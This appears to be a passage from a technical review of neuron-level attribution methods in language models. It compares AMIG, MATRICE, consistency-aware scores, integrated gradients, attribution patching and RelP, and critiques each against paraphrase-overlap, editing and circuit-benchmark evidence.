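AMIG, the multilingual method of Chen and colleagues, selects neurons in each language separately and keeps those selected in every language. Scores for the same fact can differ greatly between languages, so each language has its own cut-off, set as a share of the highest score in that language.

An intersection becomes stricter with every language one adds. A neuron that passes in each language with probability 0.8 survives 64% of the time with two languages but only 21% of the time with seven. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, give this as a likely reason why AMIG's neurons have little effect when one works with many languages. Their alternative, MATRICE, combines the scores before it applies a cut-off. If $\mu_i$ is neuron $i$'s mean score over several paraphrases and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation,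 the neuron's score in one language is

$$s_i=a\,\mu_i-b\,\sigma_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. MATRICE then rescales these scores, applies the same formula across languages, and keeps neurons above a share of the highest result.

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the formula within English and call the result a consistency-aware score. Their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and their cut-off is 0.3 times the highest combined score. Suppose one neuron scores 0.5 on every paraphrase, while another scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their combined scores are 0.35 and 0.20. If 0.35 is the highest score, the cut-off is 0.105 and both neurons pass. The 70% sharing rule would reject the second neuron, so this penalty for inconsistency is fairly mild.

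| Method | How it combines prompts | Cut-off | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIG | Intersection of languages | Share of the highest score, different for each language | Editing facts across languages |
| MATRICE | Mean minus deviation, over paraphrases and then languages | Share of the highest combined score | Suppressing and doubling neurons, with and without each stage |
| Consistency-aware score | Mean minus deviation, over paraphrases | 0.3 times the highest combined score | Erasing and replacing facts |
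| Commonality neurons | Mean over a dataset | Distance from the mean, both signs | Fine-tuning the selected neurons, and zeroing them at three cut-offs |

The last row is the rule of Huang and colleagues, whose name for the neurons it selects is commonality neurons.

The AMIG study tested the neurons shared by the two languages by suppressing and enhancing them, then computing the same sum of ratios as in its main experiment. A higher sum means a more specific effect. The study compared the results with those from editing neurons found in the other language and from editing both languages' neurons one after the other.

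| | Shared neurons | Other language's neurons | Both languages in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, multilingual BERT | 2.36 | 2.14 | 3.80 |
| English, mGPT | 2.54 | 2.40 | 4.29 |
| Chinese, multilingual BERT | 7.18 | 2.29 | 4.09 |
| Chinese, mGPT | 8.87 | 2.35 | 3.65 |

The shared neurons did better than the other language's neurons every time, though only slightly in English. Editing both languages in turn worked worse than editing the shared neurons in Chinese but clearly better in English, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general argument for language-independent neurons. The experiment also doesn't test whether language-specific cut-offs work better than a single cut-off for both languages.

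For MATRICE, Cao and colleagues wrote a dataset of 7,849 facts in seven languages, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to generate paraphrases. They then removed one stage of the method at a time. With one prompt per fact instead of several, suppressing and doubling the selected neurons had 82.5% to 86.5% of the full method's effect, depending on the model. Replacing the combined score across languages with an intersection kept 90.5% to 93.5% of the effect. Using several paraphrases seems to help, but the single-prompt version loses both the averaging and the penalty for inconsistency, so the gain could come from averaging alone. The dataset has about three prompts per fact and language, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation.

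The printed formula for rescaling across languages would also remove information about how much a neuron matters from the combined score. For each neuron, it turns the lowest of the seven language scores into 0 and the highest into 1. A neuron that scores 0.3 in six languages and 0.1 in the seventh gets six ones and a zero, and so does a neuron that scores 0.0003 in six and 0.0001 in the seventh. The code may instead rescale across the neurons within each language, which would make more sense.

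Another experiment in *One Mind, Many Tongues* shows that when the threshold is too low, erasing the selected neurons can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues erased facts by setting these neurons' weights to zero. Llama 3 8B then gave the same answers as before to only 10.1% of unrelated questions on average, compared with 7.1% when the same number of random neurons were erased. For random neurons to do that much damage, the edit must have removed a great many of them. Cao and colleagues attribute the damage to low thresholds, which they say are necessary to change a fact in several languages at once.

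### Do paraphrases select the same neurons?

If a few neurons store a fact, different wordings of the question should lead to roughly the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization*, by the team behind AMIG, tested this on 27,610 facts from ParaRel. For each fact, Chen and colleagues selected neurons separately on every paraphrase and computed

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{neurons selected on at least two paraphrases}}{\text{neurons selected on any paraphrase}}.$$

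They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. To check that the result did not depend on one attribution method, they used three: the method of Dai and colleagues, AMIG, and an adaptation of sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from a baseline to its actual embedding. The averages in the table are for the method of Dai and colleagues, and the last row follows from the rows above it.

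| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, method of Dai and colleagues | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Inconsistent facts according to all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score, inconsistent facts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average score, other facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score, all facts | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In Llama 3, only about one in 20 neurons selected for one paraphrase is also selected for at least one other. The three methods agree on this, so a quirk of one baseline is unlikely to explain it. But all three integrate gradients, so their agreement could partly reflect a shared weakness.

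A fact can score low even when a small set of neurons matters for every wording, because the score's denominator grows with the number of paraphrases. Suppose there are eight paraphrases and each yields five neurons, two that appear for every paraphrase and three that appear for that one only. The score is $2/(2+8\times3)=0.08$, so the fact counts as inconsistent. Yet the same two neurons make up 40% of every list, and the sharing rule of Dai and colleagues would return exactly those two. With only two paraphrases, the same pattern gives $2/(2+2\times3)=0.25$, and the fact counts as consistent.

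Erasing neurons gives more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues erased the neurons selected on one paraphrase and asked the question again in the original wording and in others. They also erased the neurons selected on any paraphrase, and those selected by the consistency-aware score. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Facts and erased neurons | Original wording fails | Other wordings fail | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
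|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, one paraphrase's neurons | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, one paraphrase's neurons | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, all paraphrases' neurons | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, consistency-aware score | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

For the inconsistent facts, erasing one paraphrase's neurons damaged the answer to that wording and almost no others. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention layers select which of them become active. The rise in perplexity after erasing all paraphrases' neurons is less informative, because lists that overlap less combine into a larger set, and erasing more neurons should do more damage whatever those neurons do.

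The last row complicates their conclusion. Removing the neurons selected by the consistency-aware score affected other wordings of the inconsistent facts about as often as other wordings of the consistent ones, and did little damage to unrelated answers. Some neurons therefore do matter for several wordings of the inconsistent facts. They probably score too low on individual paraphrases to pass the cut-off every time, and are found only when the scores are averaged.

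### Two prompts or two halves of a dataset

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They took 1,000 facts, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one four times, and compared the neurons selected on the five versions in pairs. The method of Dai and colleagues selected 15.3 neurons per prompt on average, and two versions of the same fact shared 37.3% of them. (The paper's introduction gives 27.5%, but its results section and summary table both give 37.3%.)

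This means that two wordings share between five and six neurons out of about 15. Huang and colleagues consider this overlap too low for a method meant to locate individual facts. It is still far above chance, since two random sets of 15 drawn from hundreds of thousands of neurons would almost never share one. A more useful comparison would be the overlap between different facts with the same relation. Dai and colleagues found that such facts shared about 30% of their neurons in BERT. If GPT-J behaved the same way, rewording a question would change the list nearly as much as asking about another country. If the overlap between facts were 5%, the 37.3% overlap between wordings would be good evidence that the method finds something specific to a fact.

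The commonality neurons have a much higher overlap. Huang and colleagues split 1,600 GSM8K problems into two subsets, averaged the scores over each, and applied their cut-off. In Llama 2 7B, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%. In their summary table, they compare this with the 37.3% overlap for facts as evidence that capabilities, unlike individual facts, can be localised.

One percentage compares two prompts, and the other compares two averages over hundreds of prompts. Suppose a neuron scores 1 on 5% of the problems and 0 on the rest. Its average over 800 problems will be close to 0.05, with a standard error of 0.008, so it is likely to be selected in both halves or in neither. Yet the chance that it scores 1 on both of two randomly chosen problems is only 1 in 400. High agreement between halves shows that the dataset is large enough to estimate the averages, but not that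 the model uses the same neurons from one problem to the next. Huang and colleagues also found that the overlap rises with the number of examples, as one would expect if averaging produces the stability.

Comparing different datasets is more informative because it tests whether the same neurons recur on new material. Neurons found on GSM8K overlapped by 92% with those from MetaMath, another set of maths problems, and by 15% with those from the code dataset, which fits the idea of a maths capability. But neurons from the two sentiment datasets, one of labelled emotions and one of film reviews, overlapped by only 43%, almost the same as those from GSM8K and the film reviews (42%). If the neurons reflected a capability for judging sentiment, the overlap between the two sentiment datasets should have been much higher.

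The number of prompts also affects another of their comparisons. They wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same sum, such as 1+1, but one asks for the answer and the other asks for Python code. The two prompts in a pair shared 15.6% of their neurons on average. The 1,000 prompts that asked for an answer shared 7.3%, and the 1,000 that asked for code shared 8.6%. According to the paper's formula, the last two figures count only neurons that recur on all 1,000 prompts, which is a far stricter requirement than recurring on two.

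### Grammar neurons from the same procedure

Even perfect agreement across prompts would not show that a neuron stores a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' 2022 procedure to grammar, with the same thresholds. One of their tests uses 1,000 sentences in which BERT must choose a determiner that agrees with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". They grouped the sentences into 283 determiner-noun combinations and searched for neurons for each one.

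One neuron in layer 10 appeared in the results for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", but in none with a plural determiner. Another, in layer 9, appeared in all the combinations with "these" or "those" and in none with a singular determiner. These neurons recur across sentences about quite different things, which is in some ways more impressive than agreement between paraphrases, but the sentences have grammatical number in common. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold patterns for producing particular words, and they do not regard these patterns as knowledge.

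They also compared grammar and facts with three measures. The first is the number of neurons that survive a sharing threshold of 70%, and the second is the threshold that finally yields two to five. The third does not depend on any threshold. It scales each prompt's list of scores to length 1, puts the $n$ lists side by side in a matrix, and uses the matrix's largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2=\frac{\sigma_1^2-1}{n-1}.$$

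The result is 1 if all the lists are proportional to each other and 0 if no two have anything in common. When every pair has the same cosine similarity, $R^2$ equals that similarity.

| | Neurons at 70% | Final sharing threshold | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner agreement, as above | 1.86 | 62% | 0.56 |
| Determiner agreement with adjectives and irregular nouns | 9.79 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Person's field of work | 0.17 | 52% | 0.40 |
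| Person's native language | 0.20 | 66% | 0.40 |
| Religion | 2.01 | 69% | 0.26 |
| Instrument a musician plays | 10.46 | 81% | 0.68 |

These measures cover much the same range for grammar and facts, so they don't distinguish the two. The differences between relations are large, and the usual practice of adjusting the threshold hides them. For a person's field of work, the average was 0.17 neurons at a threshold of 70% of prompts, so at most one fact in six had any neuron. Lowering the threshold to about half the prompts produced a list of the usual length, but on much weaker evidence. Reporting the number of neurons at a fixed threshold would show readers which facts the procedure fails on.

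A middling $R^2$ can have different causes. Suppose five of ten lists are identical, and the other five are also identical but share nothing with the first five. Then $\sigma_1^2$ is 5 and $R^2$ is $4/9$, or 0.44. Ten lists that all moderately resemble each other can produce the same value. If the prompts mixed singular and plural sentences, two perfectly reliable neurons, one for each, could therefore produce an $R^2$ that suggests weak agreement.

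### Redundancy and noisy scores

The best reply to the findings of low overlap is that the lists can differ even when the model processes every paraphrase in the same way. One reason is the cut-off itself. Take the four scores 1.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15 again, and suppose a paraphrase doubles only the first. One prompt selects three neurons and the other selects one, so they share a third of the neurons that either selects. Yet the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores is 0.98. (That figure has the opposite weakness, because the top neuron dominates it and large changes in the others hardly matter.)

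Redundancy is another possible reason. Suppose four neurons have the same effect, and each independently has an even chance of passing the cut-off on any given paraphrase. Two lists will share about half their members. Each neuron has only a 9% chance of passing on at least seven of nine prompts, so the sharing rule will return none of the four about two-thirds of the time, even though the group contributes on every prompt.

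There is some evidence that such groups exist. In the AMIG study, Chen and colleagues searched the selected neurons for pairs in which suppressing either neuron alone hardly lowers the probability of the answer, but suppressing both lowers it a great deal. They found such pairs, which they call degenerate knowledge neurons, in multilingual BERT and mGPT and in the single-language models BERT and GPT-2. They looked only at pairs to save computation, so they would have missed larger groups. The study shows that the selected neurons include backups for one another, but not that different paraphrases select different members of a pair, as the reply requires.

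Noise in the scores may add to the problem. In another experiment on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues zeroed the neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' method, and the probability of the correct answer rose for 27.4% of the samples, compared with 17.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. These percentages don't take into account how much the probability changed. If the scores exactly measured the effect of zeroing each neuron alone, zeroing any one of the selected neurons would lower the probability, and only interactions between neurons could make zeroing the whole group raise it. So either the interactions are strong or the scores often have the wrong sign.

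The editing results for Llama 3 are hard to explain by redundancy or noise. If each paraphrase's list were a random sample from one group of interchangeable neurons, erasing one list should have affected every wording similarly. But the wording used to select the neurons failed in 34% of cases and the others in 4%. Many of the neurons the method selects on a single prompt therefore seem specific to that wording. However, some neurons found with the consistency-aware score affect several wordings of the same facts, so the low overlap is not evidence that shared neurons are absent.

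Two tests could separate these explanations. Scoring the same prompt with 20 and then with several hundred integration steps would show how much of the disagreement comes from the calculation. Erasing the same number of neurons from each paraphrase's list would show how much each list affects the answers to the other paraphrases. If two lists have few neurons in common but erasing either one damages both answers, the lists contain different parts of one mechanism. If erasing each list affects only the answer to its own paraphrase, the model probably answers the two questions in different ways.

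## Single-neuron interventions as a check on the scores

When the scores pick out different neurons for two prompts, either the model processes the prompts differently or the scores are wrong. One can check the scores by changing one neuron, rerunning the model, and comparing the measured effect with what a faster method predicted. This is too slow to do for every neuron in a large model, but testing a sample shows how accurate the predictions are on average.

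### Comparing like with like

The exact integral along a path that changes only one neuron equals the effect of patching that neuron, so comparing the two can only reveal numerical error. The comparison is more informative for gradient times activation and for joint paths, because those scores can differ from the patching effect.

The comparison is fair only if the score and the intervention use the same baseline. Suppose one neuron has the value 4 and raises the probability of Dublin by 0.01 per unit, while another has the value 0.1 and raises it by 0.03 per unit. Setting each to zero lowers the probability by 0.04 and 0.003 respectively, matching their zero-baseline scores. Adding 1 to each instead raises the probability by 0.01 and 0.03, which reverses the ranking and would make accurate scores look wrong.

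The intervention and the attribution scores must also use the same target output, such as probability or log probability. Suppose zeroing one neuron lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.68 on one prompt, and zeroing another lowers it from 0.010 to 0.005 on a second prompt. The drops are 0.12 and 0.005 in probability but 0.16 and 0.69 in log probability, so the choice of output changes which neuron has the larger effect.

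### How linear the response is

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured how the probability a model assigns to the correct answer changes as one neuron's value changes. They used two BERT models and five larger ones from the Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they drew 1,000 factual prompts that it answered correctly. They then shifted randomly chosen neurons by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, requiring 100 runs per neuron for each prompt.

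The response was close to a straight line over much of this range, especially for smaller shifts. Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear if the absolute correlation between its shift and the change in probability is at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. By this standard, 92% to 97% of the sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, and 65% were linear in Qwen2.5 7B. They call the slope of the fitted line the neuron empirical gradient.

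A correlation of 0.95 allows considerable curvature. Suppose that shifting a neuron by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta+0.3\delta^2$, in suitable units. The correlation over this range is 0.951, so the neuron counts as linear. Yet lowering it by 2 changes the output by −0.8, while the gradient at the actual value predicts −2. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier report by the same team, used a stricter threshold of 0.99 and still classed 91% of the neurons tested in Llama 2 7B as linear. For a curve of the same type, a correlation of 0.99 limits the gradient's overestimate to about a third.

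Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity with a Taylor expansion. Any smooth response is approximately linear over a small change, and a single neuron has very little influence on a large model. More influential neurons might therefore show more curvature. They also tested the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, and 96% were linear in BERT-base, 88% in BERT-large and 94% in Llama 2 7B. But choosing neurons by their gradient leaves out those on a plateau, which integrated gradients is supposed to find.

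Where the response is a straight line from baseline to actual value, integration adds nothing. If $F_i(a)=c+ga$ between $b_i$ and $h_i$, the gradient is $g$ at every point, so

$$\mathrm{AP}_i=g\,(h_i-b_i)=\mathrm{GA}_i,$$

and the integrated-gradients sum gives the same number with one step or a thousand. For most BERT neurons, zero lies well within 2 of the actual value, so gradient times activation should predict zero ablation fairly well. A neuron with the value 4 has to move twice as far as the range in which Zhao and colleagues counted linear neurons, and such very active neurons are often the ones with high scores.

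### Plain and integrated gradients against the measured slopes

Zhao and colleagues then compared methods that need little computation to see which best predicts the measured slope. They propose NeurGrad, which takes the ordinary gradient and reverses its sign if the neuron's activation is negative. The table shows each method's correlation with the slopes of 100 random neurons per prompt.

| | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
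|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The first column is puzzling because the slope of a nearly straight response is nearly the gradient, so the correlation should be close to 1. Zhao and colleagues define the slope as this derivative when they explain the linearity. A likelier explanation for the sign correction, which they present as an empirical finding, is that their code shifted activations away from zero and back towards it, rather than up and down. "Increasing" a neuron from −0.1 would then mean moving it to −0.3, and the measured slope would have the opposite sign to the gradient.

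This would explain the whole column. GELU gives most BERT neurons slightly negative values (the earlier report puts the mean in BERT-base at −0.04), so most signs would be reversed. Llama's activations are positive about as often as negative, which would bring the correlation close to zero. If this is right, NeurGrad is the plain gradient expressed in the experiment's sign convention, and its near-perfect correlation in BERT is evidence that a single plain gradient is enough there. Its weaker correlation in Llama may be partly due to numerical noise, because the effects are tiny. Every method's average error was at most a few millionths of a unit of probability.

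The result for integrated gradients has a simpler explanation, which is that the score and the measured slope are different quantities. Zhao and colleagues cite the formula of Dai and colleagues, which multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's value. The score therefore estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, while the slope is an effect per unit of activation. As in the example of the two neurons with values of 4 and 0.1, the two can differ greatly even when both are exact. The correlations of 0.29 to 0.74 don't show that integrated gradients predicts the effect of zero ablation badly. A fairer test would have multiplied the gradient by the activation too, and compared both scores with the effect of setting each neuron to zero.

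The same problem affects their test of which method finds the most useful neurons. They took each method's top 1, 4 or 16 neurons and shifted them all by the same amount, between 0.1 and 1, in the direction expected to raise the answer's probability. NeurGrad's neurons raised it most. Equal shifts work best on the neurons with the steepest slopes, and NeurGrad estimates those slopes. Its selection could also include neurons that lower the probability, which were shifted the other way, whereas the integrated gradients selection included only neurons with positive scores.

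The methods differ more clearly in running time. On Llama 2 7B, the plain gradient took 0.15 seconds and integrated gradients took 19.3 seconds, about 130 times as long. Even 19.3 seconds is far too short to compute a separate path for each of the 352,256 neurons, so the code presumably varied many neurons together. That would be another reason for its scores to differ from single-neuron effects.

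### Attribution patching against full patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind avoided these mismatches when they compared scores with interventions in *AtP*. They tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating a neuron at each token position as a separate component. The score and the intervention used replacement values from the same counterfactual prompt, and both used the log probability of the correct next token. In one example, the model has to name Spain as the country Barcelona is in, and the counterfactual prompt is about Beijing.

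They were mainly interested in components that have a large effect but a low score. A component with a high score and little effect is less of a problem, because patching the top-scoring candidates one by one reveals the error. A component that scores too low is never patched, so its effect is missed. They found two causes of these low scores.

One way the gradient approximation can fail is saturation. Attention layers pass their scores through a softmax, and when one token already receives nearly all the attention, the softmax's gradient is almost zero, even if the replacement value would move the attention elsewhere. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less computation than two forward passes. This mostly helps with the queries and keys from which an attention layer computes its weights. For neurons, they measured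 the activation after the neuron's own GELU, so the approximation already excludes that nonlinearity.

The other cause, cancellation, also affects neurons. Suppose a neuron directly raises the answer's log probability by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through its effect on later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes $1.00-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the correct value.

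GradDrop addresses this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so it flags neurons worth patching but no longer estimates the effect of patching them. In Pythia-12B, it considerably raised the ranks of the most badly underestimated neurons on the Barcelona prompt. For two of the three neurons the paper highlights, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

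For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neurons across all positions, and full patching needs a forward pass for each. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Using it and then patching the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons still takes less than a millionth of the computation of full patching. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

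Attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than the other methods tested, which patched components in random order, in fixed blocks or in random subsets. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so its success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less on a set of 100 prompt pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an", because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts and averages out over many. For neurons scored over a set of prompts, the paper recommends attribution patching without either repair.

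Kramár and colleagues judged the methods by how well they ranked components, so the results don't show whether the scores are the right size. The study didn't test integrated gradients, which would correct both saturation and cancellation if applied along a single-neuron path, but would be slower than patching itself. In 2025, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced RelP, a correction that takes less compute and works by changing the rules of the backward pass. Arora and colleagues later applied RelP to neurons.

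### A score without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use neither gradients nor patching to choose neurons. They take the residual stream at the last token, just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, and turn it into word probabilities as if the model ended there. Then they add one neuron's contribution and do the same again. With $r$ for the residual stream and $w$ for the answer, the score is

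$$\log p(w\mid r+h_iv_i)-\log p(w\mid r).$$

Yu and Ananiadou compared this score with seven others, using 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used each score to select ten feed-forward neurons per question, set the parameters of all ten to zero at once, and measured the average probability of the correct answer.

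| Neurons chosen by | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Rise in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation divided by the answer's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| The answer's rank alone | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation times length of output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
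| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Ten neurons chosen by the rise in log probability account for more than half of the answer's probability in both models. Intervening on neurons chosen by methods that ignore the answer has almost no effect on its probability or even raises it. The three best methods differ only slightly.

The choice between probability and log probability matters more for which layers the selected neurons are in. In Llama, scoring by the rise in probability selected neurons only from layer 23 onwards, while the other two methods also found some from layer 17 onwards. To explain this, Yu and Ananiadou moved the last token's vector in 60 equal steps from its starting value to its final one. The answer's log probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, but its probability rose mainly over the last 20, so earlier neurons can hardly score at all when measured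 by probability.

In a larger test, removing the top 100 feed-forward neurons together with 200 units from the attention layers lowered the answer's probability by over 99% in both models. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.14%. This shows that the selected units matter as a group, but a random set is a weak baseline.

The eight methods did not include integrated gradients or any other gradient-based score. Yu and Ananiadou leave that comparison to future work. Zhao and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the rise in log probability on Llama 2 7B. The rise in log probability had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured slopes, against 0.54 for integrated gradients. Neither score estimates a slope, so this doesn't settle which one is better for choosing neurons to suppress. Computing the rise in log probability took 6.1 seconds, about 40 times as long as a plain gradient,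 although it needs no backward pass.

The score also ignores all later layers, so a neuron in layer 5 that helps the answer only by activating a neuron in layer 20 can score zero. Yu and Ananiadou look for such neurons separately, by measuring how closely their output vectors match the input weight vectors of the high-scoring neurons. Removing 1,000 of them in the shallower layers lowered the answer's probability by about 95%. The original score therefore misses many important neurons, whereas a gradient or a patching experiment covers both direct effects and effects through later layers.

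### Integrated gradients and causal tracing

*Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Chun and Hur, 2024) compared integrated gradients with causal tracing. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, damages the representation of the subject, such as "Ireland", then restores the original activations in one part of the model to see how far the answer recovers. In GPT2-XL, averaged over 500 prompts, integrated gradients pointed to the earliest layers and causal tracing to layers near the middle.

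They then edited facts in the layers that each method had chosen. For the edits, they used ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which changes several. The table shows, in percent, how often the edits worked and how often unrelated answers stayed the same.

| | Layers edited | Edit worked | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, integrated gradients | 1 | 65.6 | 56.9 |
| ROME, causal tracing | 17 | 99.9 | 67.8 |
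| MEMIT, integrated gradients | 1–5 | 48.3 | 88.0 |
| MEMIT, causal tracing | 13–17 | 64.4 | 81.9 |

Edits worked much better at the layers from causal tracing. Chun and Hur conclude that integrated gradients better preserves unrelated knowledge, but this holds only for MEMIT. With ROME, the layer from integrated gradients did worse on both measures.

This is weak evidence about neurons, because the study is two pages long, covers one model and one dataset, and adds up neuron scores to choose whole layers. Besides integration, the two methods differ in their starting points and in what they change. Integrated gradients changed individual neurons, using a zero baseline, while the causal tracing experiment started from a damaged prompt and restored ten feed-forward layers at a time, so the methods could disagree even if both were exact. A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stored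 the fact, since changing a layer can override information from elsewhere.

### Neurons with backups

If two neurons are redundant, removing either one alone doesn't change the model's prediction, so scores that perfectly matched single-neuron effects would still miss both.

A backup can also become active only after the original neuron is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of Dublin, and removing it causes a neuron in a later layer to add 1.8. Patching then shows an effect of only 0.2. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching gives such components little weight, and suggest that GradDrop may partly correct for this because one of its backward passes blocks the later layer's response. Yu and Ananiadou's score avoids this problem because it measures the neuron's own contribution before any later layer can respond.

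Changing several neurons at once may not reveal the backups either. Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 random neurons together by up to 0.5 each, and the predicted and actual changes in probability still had a correlation of at least 0.7. But a small random group would seldom include two neurons with the same function. The correlation can also be high when the predicted change is consistently twice the actual change.

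Another experiment used the gradients of 64 neurons at a time to predict the right option in multiple-choice tasks. Even the sets ranked as least useful did better than guessing. This shows that many neurons carry information about the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would use one set if another were missing.

Kramár and colleagues designed a check for large effects that attribution patching has missed. It patches random subsets of the remaining components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given neuron. In their experiments, each subset contained 1% or 3% of the components. For example, two neurons might fully replace each other, so that removing both has an effect of 1 and removing either alone has no effect. At 3%, a subset that contains one of them also contains the other only 3% of the time, so the estimated effect of each is 0.03 and both would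 appear unimportant.

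## Circuit benchmarks that rank the methods

Patching one neuron, or a small random group, can miss neurons that substitute for one another. A circuit benchmark instead tests a whole selection at once. It ranks all neurons by a method's scores, keeps the top $k$, replaces the activations of the rest and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. Repeating this for many values of $k$ gives a curve, so methods can be compared without choosing an attribution threshold. A better method recovers the behaviour with fewer neurons.

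### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $m(C)$ be the average target output over the test prompts when only the neurons in circuit $C$ keep their own activations. Let $m(\varnothing)$ be the output when every neuron has its replacement value, and $m(M)$ the output of the unaltered model. Arora and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

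A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because keeping only its neurons preserves the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because removing only its neurons destroys the behaviour. This completeness measures a set of neurons and is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which requires attribution scores to add up to a known total.

The redundant pair $F=a+b-ab$ shows why both measures are necessary. With actual values of 1 and replacement values of 0, the circuit $\{a\}$ has a faithfulness of 1, since $a$ alone keeps the output at 1. But its completeness is also 1, because $b$ keeps the output at 1 when $a$ is set to 0. For the cooperating pair $F=ab$, the same circuit scores 0 on both measures. In each case, only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests.

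### Verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues ran this test on their four verb tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. In the easiest task, the model should continue a prompt like "The parents" with "are". A harder one puts a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Using integrated gradients as the scoring method, they found the hundredfold advantage of neurons over layer-output coordinates. They found about the same ratio in Google's Gemma 2 2B and a similar pattern in the 9B version.

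The distribution of the scores helps explain the difference. Neurons had more extreme scores than the other units, so a few of them accounted for more of the total. High-scoring neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when both were scored with integrated gradients.

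That gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.75 million neurons across the positions of a six-token prompt. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, including those with a zero baseline, and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

Dai and colleagues' procedure produces lists far shorter than a 200-neuron circuit. For the task with the distracting noun, the highest average integrated-gradients score was 0.516, so a cut-off at 0.2 times the maximum would be 0.103, and only about 20 neurons exceed it. A list this short can contain the most influential neurons and still omit many of the neurons that the task requires.

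### How RelP changes the gradient

RelP is gradient times activation with a modified backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged, so all activations keep their real values. In the backward pass, RelP treats three quantities as constants: the number a normalisation layer divides each vector by, the sigmoid factor in SiLU, and the weights attention uses to combine tokens. It also halves the gradient where two branches are multiplied together, which prevents the doubling in Llama's gated layers.

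Normalisation shows why this can help. Llama divides each vector by its root mean square, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. By Euler's theorem, the products of each coordinate and its gradient therefore sum to zero. For the vector $(3,4)$, the root mean square is 3.54 and the first coordinate of the result is $3/3.54=0.85$, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives +0.54 for the first input and −0.54 for the second. Treating the divisor as a constant gives 0.85 for the first input and 0 for the second.

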